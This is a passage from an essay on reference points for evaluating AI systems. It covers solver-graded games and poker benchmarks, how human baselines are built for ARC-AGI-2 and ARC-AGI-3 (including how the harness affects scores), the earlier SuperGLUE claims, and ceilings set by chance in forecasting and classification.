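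A strategy's *exploitability* is how much less it scores than equilibrium play when each faces an opponent who plays the best response to it. This is easy to calculate in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. The equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, which averages 0 against any opponent. Suppose also that every known opponent plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each.

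| Strategy | Average against equilibrium play | Average against the known opponents | Average against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock half the time, the others a quarter each | 0 | +0.06 | −0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | +0.25 | −1 |

Against opponents who play scissors half the time and paper a quarter of the time, always playing rock gains an average of 0.25 per round. This strategy beats every known opponent and would top any league table. But its exploitability is 1, the highest possible, because an opponent who switched to paper would win every round. The equilibrium player can't be exploited, but it gains nothing on average from these weak opponents. A tournament and an exploitability calculation would therefore rank the two strategies in opposite orders.

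A player who wants to win money from weak opponents may therefore do better by deviating from the equilibrium and accepting some risk. Li (2026) built a poker agent that estimates how its opponent plays and switches between safe and exploitative strategies. It still failed to beat Slumbot, a strong poker program that plays close to equilibrium.

### What "essentially solved" meant in poker

Heads-up limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019). In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially weakly solved it. Their algorithm, CFR+, plays against itself, tracks how much better each alternative action would have done, and gradually shifts toward those that would have done better.

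*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) reports that the final strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and the other is half its size. For comparison, a player who folded every hand would lose an average of 750 thousandths.

Bowling and colleagues called heads-up limit Texas hold'em "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to tell their strategy from a perfect one. An opponent using the best counter-strategy would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand. If the standard deviation is about 5 big blinds per hand, that opponent would need about (1.64 × 5 / 0.000986)² hands, or 69 million, before its winnings could be distinguished from luck at the 95% level. At 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, that would take 79 years.

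Other researchers later found a gap in the proof that CFR+ always approaches an equilibrium, and *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) fixed the proof. The gap didn't affect the poker result, because Bowling and colleagues had calculated the exploitability of the finished strategy directly.

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and nobody has solved it. Programs have beaten professional players, but this is evidence of superhuman rather than perfect play.

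### Language models against solvers

Rada and Lisý found that the strongest models they tested were nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe and Nim but poor at Connect Four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against a good but imperfect search program and lost all 30. The models moved first in half the games, so they began 15 of them with a forced win. They lasted about ten moves each on average, while a perfect player can always survive for at least 20.

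For Connect Four, the researchers reported win rates and game lengths instead of grading each move, because they considered the game too large to solve easily. They could have graded each move with Boige and colleagues' solver, which evaluates any position in under a second.

The choice of move-by-move measure also matters. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether each move was among the solver's top three. OpenAI's o1 chose a top-three move on 83.1% of its Connect Four turns, yet scored 0% in games against the solver. With seven columns open, a random choice would be in the top three 43% of the time, and the third-best move may lose a game that the best move would win.

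Rada and Lisý also tested whether the models were just recalling familiar positions, by disguising tic-tac-toe as other games. In one disguise, players claim jump lengths from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 crosses a river. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 100% in every version. They conclude that performance is largely unaffected, which seems too strong for the weaker models. In the river version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from 96% to 70% and Qwen 3.5 from 95% to 72%.

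#### Grading beliefs as well as actions

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) graded three small open models at every decision in five games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker. They compared the models' play with equilibrium strategies computed using CFR+, each with an exploitability of at most 0.013% of the game's largest payoff. They also asked the models to state the probability of each possible hidden state, such as which card the opponent held, and compared these answers with the correct probabilities for play against an equilibrium opponent.

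On average, a model would have had to move 25–29% of its probability to reach the correct values. Compared with a player who calls every possibility equally likely, the models closed 16–29% of the gap to a perfect score. But a player who states the starting probabilities and never updates them did better than all three models. With that player as the floor, the models' normalized scores fall to between −43% and −73%. The models' gain over the first player suggests that they learned something from the play, but they would apparently have done better to ignore it.

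The models' actions often didn't fit their own stated beliefs either. They chose a best response to those beliefs 39–53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random choices. The mismatch may partly come from the prompts, because the question about beliefs described the opponent as unexploitable and the question about actions didn't.

Kingston and colleagues may be counting some good decisions as errors. A game can have several equilibria, and they compare the models with only one. Their measures also penalize a model for taking advantage of a weak opponent's habits.

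#### The GTO Wizard poker benchmark

Language models can also play no-limit hold'em against a program that is close to equilibrium. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI and corrected the results for luck. Players take turns in each seat, so nobody can expect to beat exact equilibrium play, and the ceiling on average winnings is about 0. The table shows some of their results normalized with two different floors.

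| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Normalized, always folding = 0 | Normalized, random play = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (highest reasoning setting) | −16.0 | 75% | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 36% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | −111% | 52% |

Folding every hand loses 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and random play loses 284.9. Folding is the better floor because it takes no skill and loses far less. By that standard, GPT-4o had no useful poker ability, although it does quite well compared with random play.

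A score of 0 on this benchmark wouldn't prove that a model plays an equilibrium strategy. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't punish a player for choosing reasonable actions too predictably. Provost and colleagues expect the models to be highly exploitable. In one common situation, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent would know when to fold. Some of its losses came from misreading its own cards, which it did in about 2% of hands.

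In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models advice written by expert players for the exact situation in each hand. With this advice, GPT-5.5's losses against GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The paper says this outperforms Slumbot, which had lost 19.4 to the same program, but GPT-5.5 lost less than Slumbot even without the advice. Losing less to one opponent also doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would beat Slumbot or that it is harder to exploit.

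### Are solved games too small to matter?

Most solved games are small and have fixed rules. An agent's mistakes in Connect Four may be a poor guide to how well it can write software or run a shop. Kong and colleagues warn against applying their results even to other games. Boige and colleagues had no practical solver for Othello or 9×9 Go, so they fell back on matches against another program.

Evaluators use win rates and ratings on large tasks without knowing how accurate those measures are, and they can find out only on tasks where the right answer is known. In one Connect Four game, a solver found five outcome-changing blunders, even though the player who should win under perfect play did win. Nobody could count such blunders in a full game of Go, and there is no reason to think that the final result is more informative there. Solved games are therefore more useful for testing measures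 than for predicting what an agent can do elsewhere.

Boige and colleagues also use artificial games built around known answers, much like the planted chip layouts of the previous section, and can make them deeper or wider as needed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses no solver and instead compares Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. A difference between the two evaluations shows that at least one is wrong, but the check misses errors that both share.

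## Human performance as the reference point

Few tasks have a solver, so evaluators often compare AI systems with people. The "human level" on a task depends on which people take the test, how the evaluator combines their scores, what they are paid for, how much time they get and which tools they can use.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's leaderboard gives the human score as 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, but no individual scored 100%.

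*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 407 people tested on a large pool of candidate puzzles. The average person tried about 33 of the 1,848 test grids, so nobody took the whole benchmark. A puzzle qualified if at least two people solved it within two tries. For puzzles with several test grids, solving one was enough.

A panel that passes a puzzle when at least two members solve it does much better than its members do individually. If ten people can each solve a random half of the puzzles, the chance that at least two of them solve a given puzzle is 98.9%, so the panel would pass nearly every puzzle even though each member scores 50%. Dropping the puzzles the panel fails then raises its score to 100%.

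The same round of testing produced several other human scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate on the final puzzles, averaged by puzzle |
| 66% | Success rate over all attempts at the final test grids |
| 62% | Success rate over all attempts, including puzzles that were later dropped |
| About 53% or lower | Average success on the 120 semi-private puzzles |

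The last row is the most relevant to AI scores, because ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private puzzles. Its figure is an estimate based on a chart of how many people solved each puzzle. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried a puzzle solved it. The 75% figure is probably higher because it includes easier puzzles meant for training.

The average might have been higher if people had tried harder. They received $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping hard ones. A skipped puzzle still counted as an attempt if they had looked at it for more than five seconds. But some puzzles may be extremely hard. Even if only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is a 26% chance that at least two people in a panel of ten will solve it.

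The first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, has a listed human score of 98%, which is a single person's result on all 100 private puzzles. The H-ARC study later tested 1,729 online workers on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, and they averaged 64% on the evaluation set. ARC-AGI-2 is considerably harder for people than ARC-AGI-1, but its listed human score is 100%, so comparing the listed scores would make it look slightly easier.

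Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a competition entry called Fields Model scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles in December 2026. That is below the listed human score but far above what an average person would get.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

ARC Prize released its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, takes one action at a time, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, which get harder. The benchmark measures how many actions a player needs to learn and finish each level. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can think for any length of time between moves.

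The score for a completed level is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. The human number comes from people who had never seen the game. If it is 10 and the agent also takes 10 actions, the agent scores 100%. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 actions it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. (The formula in the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32. But the report's text gives a maximum of 115%, and so does the official scorer, as described in *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games.)

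Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error heavily. It also means the score isn't a percentage of human ability in any ordinary sense. An agent that finished every level of every game with twice as many actions as the human reference would score 25%, although many people would call its performance close to human.

The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. ARC Prize's scoring rules cap the score of an agent that completes only the first four at (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. Without this cap, an agent that scored 1.15 on all four would get 76.7%.

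The extra 15% can make up for a slow level if the agent finishes the game. If it scores 115% on each of the first four levels, it needs only 70% on the last to get 100% for the game, so it can take about 20% more actions on that level than the human reference.

ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because long runs are expensive. An agent that finishes just within that limit scores 4% on the level, so a slower agent loses little there by being stopped. It probably loses more on the later levels, which it never gets to try.

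### Who the median player is

At launch, the human reference for ARC-AGI-3 was the second-best of about ten players, and the score for each level could not exceed 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize soon changed the reference to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing how it scores performance against the human reference. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, so a lucky guess could set a reference that nobody else could match by skill. Players who easily beat the reference on most levels could also score below 100% overall because of one bad level. Both seem like good reasons. ARC Prize calls the effect of the change marginal, with scores rising by 0.5 percentage points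 for people and AI.

That figure is a poor guide to how the change affects a strong agent. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 20 actions and the median player in 30. An agent that took 300 actions would go from 0.44% to 1%, a gain of about half a point. An agent that took 30 would go from 44% to 100%. The effect on AI scores was small because the models of the time scored close to zero. A rise of only half a point in human scores is harder to explain, unless the second-best and median players usually took almost the same number of actions.

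The median also leaves out everyone who failed. For each level, ARC Prize ranks only the players who completed it, and takes the slower of the middle two if the number is even. The published results for the 25 public games show how many people this excludes. A selection:

| Game | Players | Finished the game |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
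| su15 | 13 | 3 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, most of the people who tried didn't finish. Only two of the twelve people who played sp80 completed its last level, and the "median player" for that level is the slower of those two, because the median excludes the other ten. The median of all twelve players completed two of the game's six levels, which would score at most 14%.

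The same calculation is possible for every public game except lp85, for which ARC Prize lists only the ten best results. A person who got as far as the median player in each of the other 24 games would average at most about 66%, even with perfect efficiency. The human score of 100% therefore represents someone who finishes every game, which is much better than the typical person in the study did. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder for both people and AI.

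But the study may also underestimate people. Players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop, yet *ARC-AGI-3* reports that unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes. Players earned $5 for each game they solved, similar to the pay for ARC-AGI-2, so leaving a hard game early made financial sense. The researchers excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort. Paying more for the hard games would probably have raised the share of people who finished.

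The players were members of the public who came to a testing center in San Francisco. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the test with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Such a sample would be much better for claims about people in general, but it would be expensive to assemble for 135 games.

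### From below 1% to 100%

Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. The technical report later listed Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. The change of reference can't be the only cause of the differences between the lists, since an easier reference wouldn't lower GPT-5.4's score. Differences this small are not worth interpreting.

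*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July the best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed how much the harness affected scores. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condensed long histories so that they still fit in its context window. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of the game cd82, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

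GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September with ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results and says ARC Prize will keep publishing results from both harnesses.

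ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should manage under those conditions. The second harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The human players didn't have to forget everything between moves except their own notes.

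A harness can also give the model advantages that people didn't have. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third setup where it could write and run code, and it wrote maze solvers and programs that predicted how guards would move. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize rightly treats this as a result for the model plus its tools. To get their 99% on the public games, Zeng and colleagues used another model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, while each person had a single attempt.

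The harness also affects how models rank. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

An agent can match people on the number of actions and still cost more. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human players cost ARC Prize about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonuses. People were far cheaper, even though most human attempts at the public games failed.

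### Above the human reference

With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. The official score for that run was 98.6%, which does not measure how far ahead of people the model was.

An agent reaches the level cap by using only slightly fewer actions than the human reference. If the reference is 100 actions, an agent that takes 93 gets the maximum of 1.15, and so does one that takes 40. The total score is also capped at 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 100%, so a successor that needed half as many actions would get the same score.

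The next table shows four agents' scores on an invented level where the median player takes 60 actions and the shortest possible solution takes 15. Each scale uses the human reference differently.

| Agent's actions | ARC-AGI-3 level score | Same formula, no cap | Shortest solution as 100% | Gap closed from human to shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 25% | 25% | 1.6% | −133% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
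| 30 | 115% | 400% | 25% | 67% |
| 15 | 115% | 1,600% | 100% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 score treats the human reference as a ceiling or nearly one. Without the cap, the reference is a point in the middle of an open-ended scale, like the tester's score in the Atari games. In the last column, the reference is the floor. All three scales are legitimate, but only the uncapped score and the last column show that the agent with 30 actions could still improve.

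This choice changed which model ranked first in *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced puzzle games with hidden rules, where the player draws a path across a grid. Scores used the ARC-AGI-3 formula. The human reference was the average successful player on the research team, and those players hadn't seen the rules. The puzzles are small enough for a program to list every possible path, so the shortest solution is known exactly. The table gives scores for the first five levels of 17 private games, each played five times.

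| Model | Human reference, capped | Human reference, no cap | Shortest solution as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | **36.4** | 156.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 210.9 | **21.2** |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | **224.1** | 19.5 |

The runs are the same in every column. Opus 5's lead in the last column is too small to mean much, but the middle column reverses the order of the first. All three models also score above 100 in the middle column, which would suggest they are better than people, although each solved only about 24% of the games' levels. Most of those totals must come from a few levels where a model was much quicker than the human players. This is a good reason to cap scores on a human scale. A scale based on the shortest solution doesn't need a cap, because no agent can exceed 100%.

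ARC Prize hasn't published shortest solutions for most of its games. The technical report defines an "optimal playthrough", an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules, and charts it for one game, ls20. The official scores don't use it. ARC Prize could probably calculate the exact minimum for some levels, because its developers mapped levels as networks of game states and the actions that connect them. If such a map is complete, a routine search can find the shortest route to a win.

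The shortest solution would be a harsh reference by itself, since a first-time player has to spend some actions learning how the game works, and this can take many actions. When Ning and colleagues told Opus 5 the rules of eight other games, its score rose from 59.9 to 97.8. The technical report also gives the fewest actions that any first-time player took on each level. People achieved this without knowing the rules, so it would make a sensible second reference above the median.

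An even simpler remedy is to publish the number of actions next to the score. *VISTA* does this so that readers can distinguish runs with the same score.

### Earlier claims of superhuman reading

SuperGLUE, released in 2019, is a set of ten tests of English understanding, and its leaderboard included a human score for each. By 2023 the best systems had passed the human score on six of the ten, and the human baseline had fallen to eighth place overall. Some researchers concluded that the systems were superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how those human scores were produced.

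On almost every test, people answered only a small share of the questions. On six of the tests they answered 100, which was 3% of the full set in the case of BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ and the best system scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the system's lead could easily be due to chance.

The tests also combined people's answers in different ways. Most took a majority vote, but one averaged the individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 94% of the time. On the test that used averaging, people scored 80.0%, while the five leading systems all scored below 78%. A majority vote might have widened that gap. The human scores on these tests therefore aren't comparable with each other or with a machine's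 scores.

Pay for human participants ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some researchers didn't report it. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the poor human results. The test that paid $3.60 an hour was one of those on which systems outscored people.

Some of the answer keys were wrong too. One question in the reading test MultiRC asked what changes an object's motion. The key marked "mass of the object" as correct and "the object's mass" as incorrect. A system trained on similar questions can learn the habits of whoever wrote the key, but a careful person can't. On MultiRC, the best system led people by 7.8 points.

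Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, but they also had no evidence that people were better, because nobody had run a fair comparison. Language models have improved enormously since then, so the paper doesn't show what they can do today. Its criticisms of the human scores still apply to any benchmark that uses such scores.

### How time changes the winner

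A time limit alone can determine the outcome of a comparison. RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published in 2024, has seven research engineering tasks in machine learning. On each task, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts.

When agents and experts both had two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. So the same agents were well above or well below expert level, depending on the time allowed. People probably need much of the first two hours to understand the code, while an agent can read it in minutes.

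A score of 1 represents the reference solution, a good solution that people can achieve in a day. About a quarter of the expert attempts matched or beat it, so 1 isn't the ceiling, and an agent that reaches it may still have room to improve.

Today's agents are much stronger than those of 2024, so human scores would now overtake theirs later, if at all. Plotting human and agent scores against time is still useful, because a single "human level" line can't serve both a company that wants an answer within two hours and one that can wait a week.

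### Why human references are still useful

Human references still have advantages. Most readers can't tell whether finishing an unfamiliar game in 40 actions is good, but they can if they know that a typical successful player needed 80. People deciding whether to use an AI system often want to compare it with the person who does the work now, and may not care how close it is to a theoretical maximum.

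Human scores can serve as a reference point on tasks for which nobody can calculate an optimum, such as summarizing a report or negotiating with a supplier. A person's score is also known to be attainable under the conditions in which they were tested, unlike the $63,000 calculated for Vending-Bench 2.

Sometimes a test is meant to compare AI with humans. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The right comparison is therefore with people who are learning the game for the first time, and an agent that matches them has passed even if its solution is far from the shortest. ARC Prize can reasonably set 100% at that level, but a score of 100% doesn't mean that the agent played perfectly or that later models can't do better.

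A human score is only useful if readers know where it came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had. It also asks what resources the participants had and how their test differed from the AI's. If developers summarize the human scores differently from the AI's, for example with a median for one and a mean for the other, they should explain why.

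For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published move-by-move records of all 342 human attempts at the public games. Anyone who disagrees with its choice of reference can recalculate the scores by including the players who failed, or by using the best player instead of the median.

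## Ceilings set by chance

Even the best possible player can fall well short of a perfect score when part of the outcome is luck. In Klondike, the solitaire game in Microsoft Windows, some deals are impossible to win. *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games* (Blake and Gent, 2019) estimates, from running a solver on random deals, that about 82% are winnable when every card is visible, with a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points. A program that wins 60% of random deals under that condition has reached 73% of the ceiling. In FreeCell, another Windows solitaire game, 60% would be a poor result, because only one of the original version's 32,000 deals is impossible.

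The 82% ceiling applies only to a player who can see the face-down cards. An ordinary player sometimes has to choose between two moves that look equally good, and the wrong one can lose the game. The ceiling for ordinary play is therefore lower, but nobody has worked it out. *Lower Bounding Klondike Solitaire with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Bjarnason, Fern and Tadepalli, 2009) describes a program that won about 35% of its games without seeing the hidden cards. That puts the ordinary ceiling between about 35% and 82%, so the program's win rate was between about 43% and 100% of that ceiling.

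Chance also limits how accurate predictions can be. *Irreducible error* is the error that even the best possible predictor makes because the outcome is partly random given the inputs. In classification, the lowest possible error rate is called the *Bayes error*. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain set of test results recover. The best prediction for every patient with those results is recovery, and it will be wrong 30% of the time.

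More intelligence can't reduce that 30%, but more information can. Suppose a new blood test splits the patients into two equal groups, and 95% of one group recover but only 45% of the other. The best predictions are now wrong for 5% of the first group and 45% of the second, so the Bayes error falls to 25%. An error is only ever irreducible for a given set of inputs. (Wrong answer keys also keep scores below 100%, but correcting the key removes that limit.)

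### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give a probability instead of a yes or no. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

If events of a certain kind happen with probability 0.7, the best forecast is 70%, which has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other forecast *q* has an expected score of 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)². The table compares five forecasts with a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens.

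| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Gap closed if the ceiling is 0 | Gap closed if the ceiling is 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.22 | 12% | 75% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 16% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 12% | 75% |
| 100% | 0.30 | −20% | −125% |

A forecaster with a score of 0.22 has closed three quarters of the gap between always saying 50% and the best achievable score. Someone who assumed that a score of 0 was possible would think the forecaster had made little progress. In the last row, always saying 100% gives the right answer 70% of the time, but its false confidence makes it score worse than always saying 50%.

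Small differences like these take a lot of data to detect. Distinguishing a forecaster who says 60% from one who says 70% takes more than 300 independent questions at the usual 95% level. In a short test, a forecaster can also beat the ceiling by luck. If 75 out of 100 events with a 70% chance happen, saying 70% every time scores 0.19, which is better than the ceiling of 0.21. So a single score slightly better than the ceiling is not suspicious in the way that a GPU kernel faster than its hardware limit is.

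### Models and superforecasters

Real-world forecasting questions don't come with known probabilities, so nobody can calculate the best possible score for them, and evaluators use a human reference instead. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks for the probabilities of future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of figures such as share prices and conflict deaths. Its human reference is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

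In October 2025, superforecasters still led every model, with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute later put the gap at 0.017, about a year of progress, and projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that models would catch up in November 2026.

AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no model had done before. On the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters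 on a preliminary leaderboard.

A test of whether Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common if they were. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with both parity and a modest human lead.

The superforecasters also haven't answered the same questions as the models. They made their forecasts in mid-2024, and the institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects to this, and adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time, while AI developers now know exactly where the database questions come from. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objections are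 reasonable. The institute itself says the comparison gets less reliable with time, and in July it planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

ForecastBench converts its scores to a Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, reported a superforecaster median of 69.3 when that median still ranked first. Even the best possible forecaster must lose some of the remaining 30.7 points to chance, so the room for improvement is smaller than that.

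The formula "one minus the square root of the Brier score" fits all three of the index's fixed points. If the index uses this formula, a forecaster predicting events that each have a 70% chance of happening would score only 54%, even if they knew those probabilities exactly. ForecastBench's questions must be easier than that on average, since superforecasters score much higher, but nobody knows how much easier. Superforecasters are a human reference that models may pass, which is why the institute says the benchmark isn't saturated, but this doesn't show how far above that reference a model could score.

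### Estimating the irreducible error

The simplest way to estimate a ceiling set by chance is to ask many people the same question. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida et al., 2023) uses *soft labels*, which record how likely each category is instead of naming one. If 80% of people say that a blurry photo shows a cat and 20% say a dog, the best guess is "cat", and it has a 20% chance of being wrong. Averaging this chance over all the photos gives the Bayes error. The method needs only the labels, not the photos or a trained model.

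Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error for CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 human labels each, after grouping its ten categories into two. They concluded that a leading image classifier had reached or nearly reached the Bayes error. A classifier with an error rate clearly below that would have been suspect, because it would probably have adapted to the test set.

The method is accurate only if the spread of people's answers matches the real uncertainty. Careless labelers make the task look more random than it is, and too few labelers make it look less random. For example, if a photo is equally likely to have either of two labels and only two people label it, they agree half the time, and the method then estimates an error of 0%. Its average estimate is 25%, but the correct figure is 50%.

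Theisen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, avoided human labels by generating images whose Bayes error they could compute. As a simpler example with single numbers, suppose the numbers in each of two categories follow a bell curve, and the centers are two standard deviations apart. The best rule splits the categories at the midpoint between the centers and is wrong 16% of the time. Doubling every number leaves the lowest possible error rate at 16%, because anyone could undo the doubling.

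Theisen and colleagues used a type of image generator that turns bell-curve noise into pictures through reversible steps, so the pictures have the same Bayes error as the noise. By changing one setting in the generator, they could produce data sets with almost any Bayes error. Leading classifiers came very close to the optimum on some of these data sets but not on others. The ceilings are exact only for the generated images, which, like the planted chip layouts, may lack whatever makes real examples hard.

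Economists have gone a step further and built the ceiling into the score. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a theory's *completeness* as

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

The gap closed can be calculated with an estimate of the irreducible error as the ceiling. To estimate that error, researchers collect many people's responses to the same situation and predict the average response. No theory that uses only the situation can predict more accurately.

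Cumulative prospect theory is about 95% complete for predicting how much money people think a gamble is worth, so a better theory could hardly improve on it with the same inputs. But when people made up sequences of eight coin flips, existing theories were less than 20% complete for predicting the last flip from the first seven. Even the best predictor of the last flip barely beat a constant 50% forecast, so a reader who saw only the raw errors might have thought there was nothing left to explain.

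The method needs many responses to each situation. That is easy with seven coin flips, which have only 128 possible orders, but impractical with essays or photographs, which almost never repeat. With too few responses, the averages are noisy, which makes the irreducible error look larger than it is and the theory look more complete. As with the patients, the figure also depends on the inputs, so a theory that used each person's age or wealth as well might score above 100%.

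### The entropy of text

A language model also makes forecasts, giving a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate." If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 20% after the first three words, its loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The model's *loss* on a text is the average of these token losses, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so a loss of 1.61 is a perplexity of 5.

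*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that a model's predictions can compress a text losslessly, and that the number of bits needed is almost exactly the model's total loss on the text, using base-2 logarithms, so better predictors need fewer bits.

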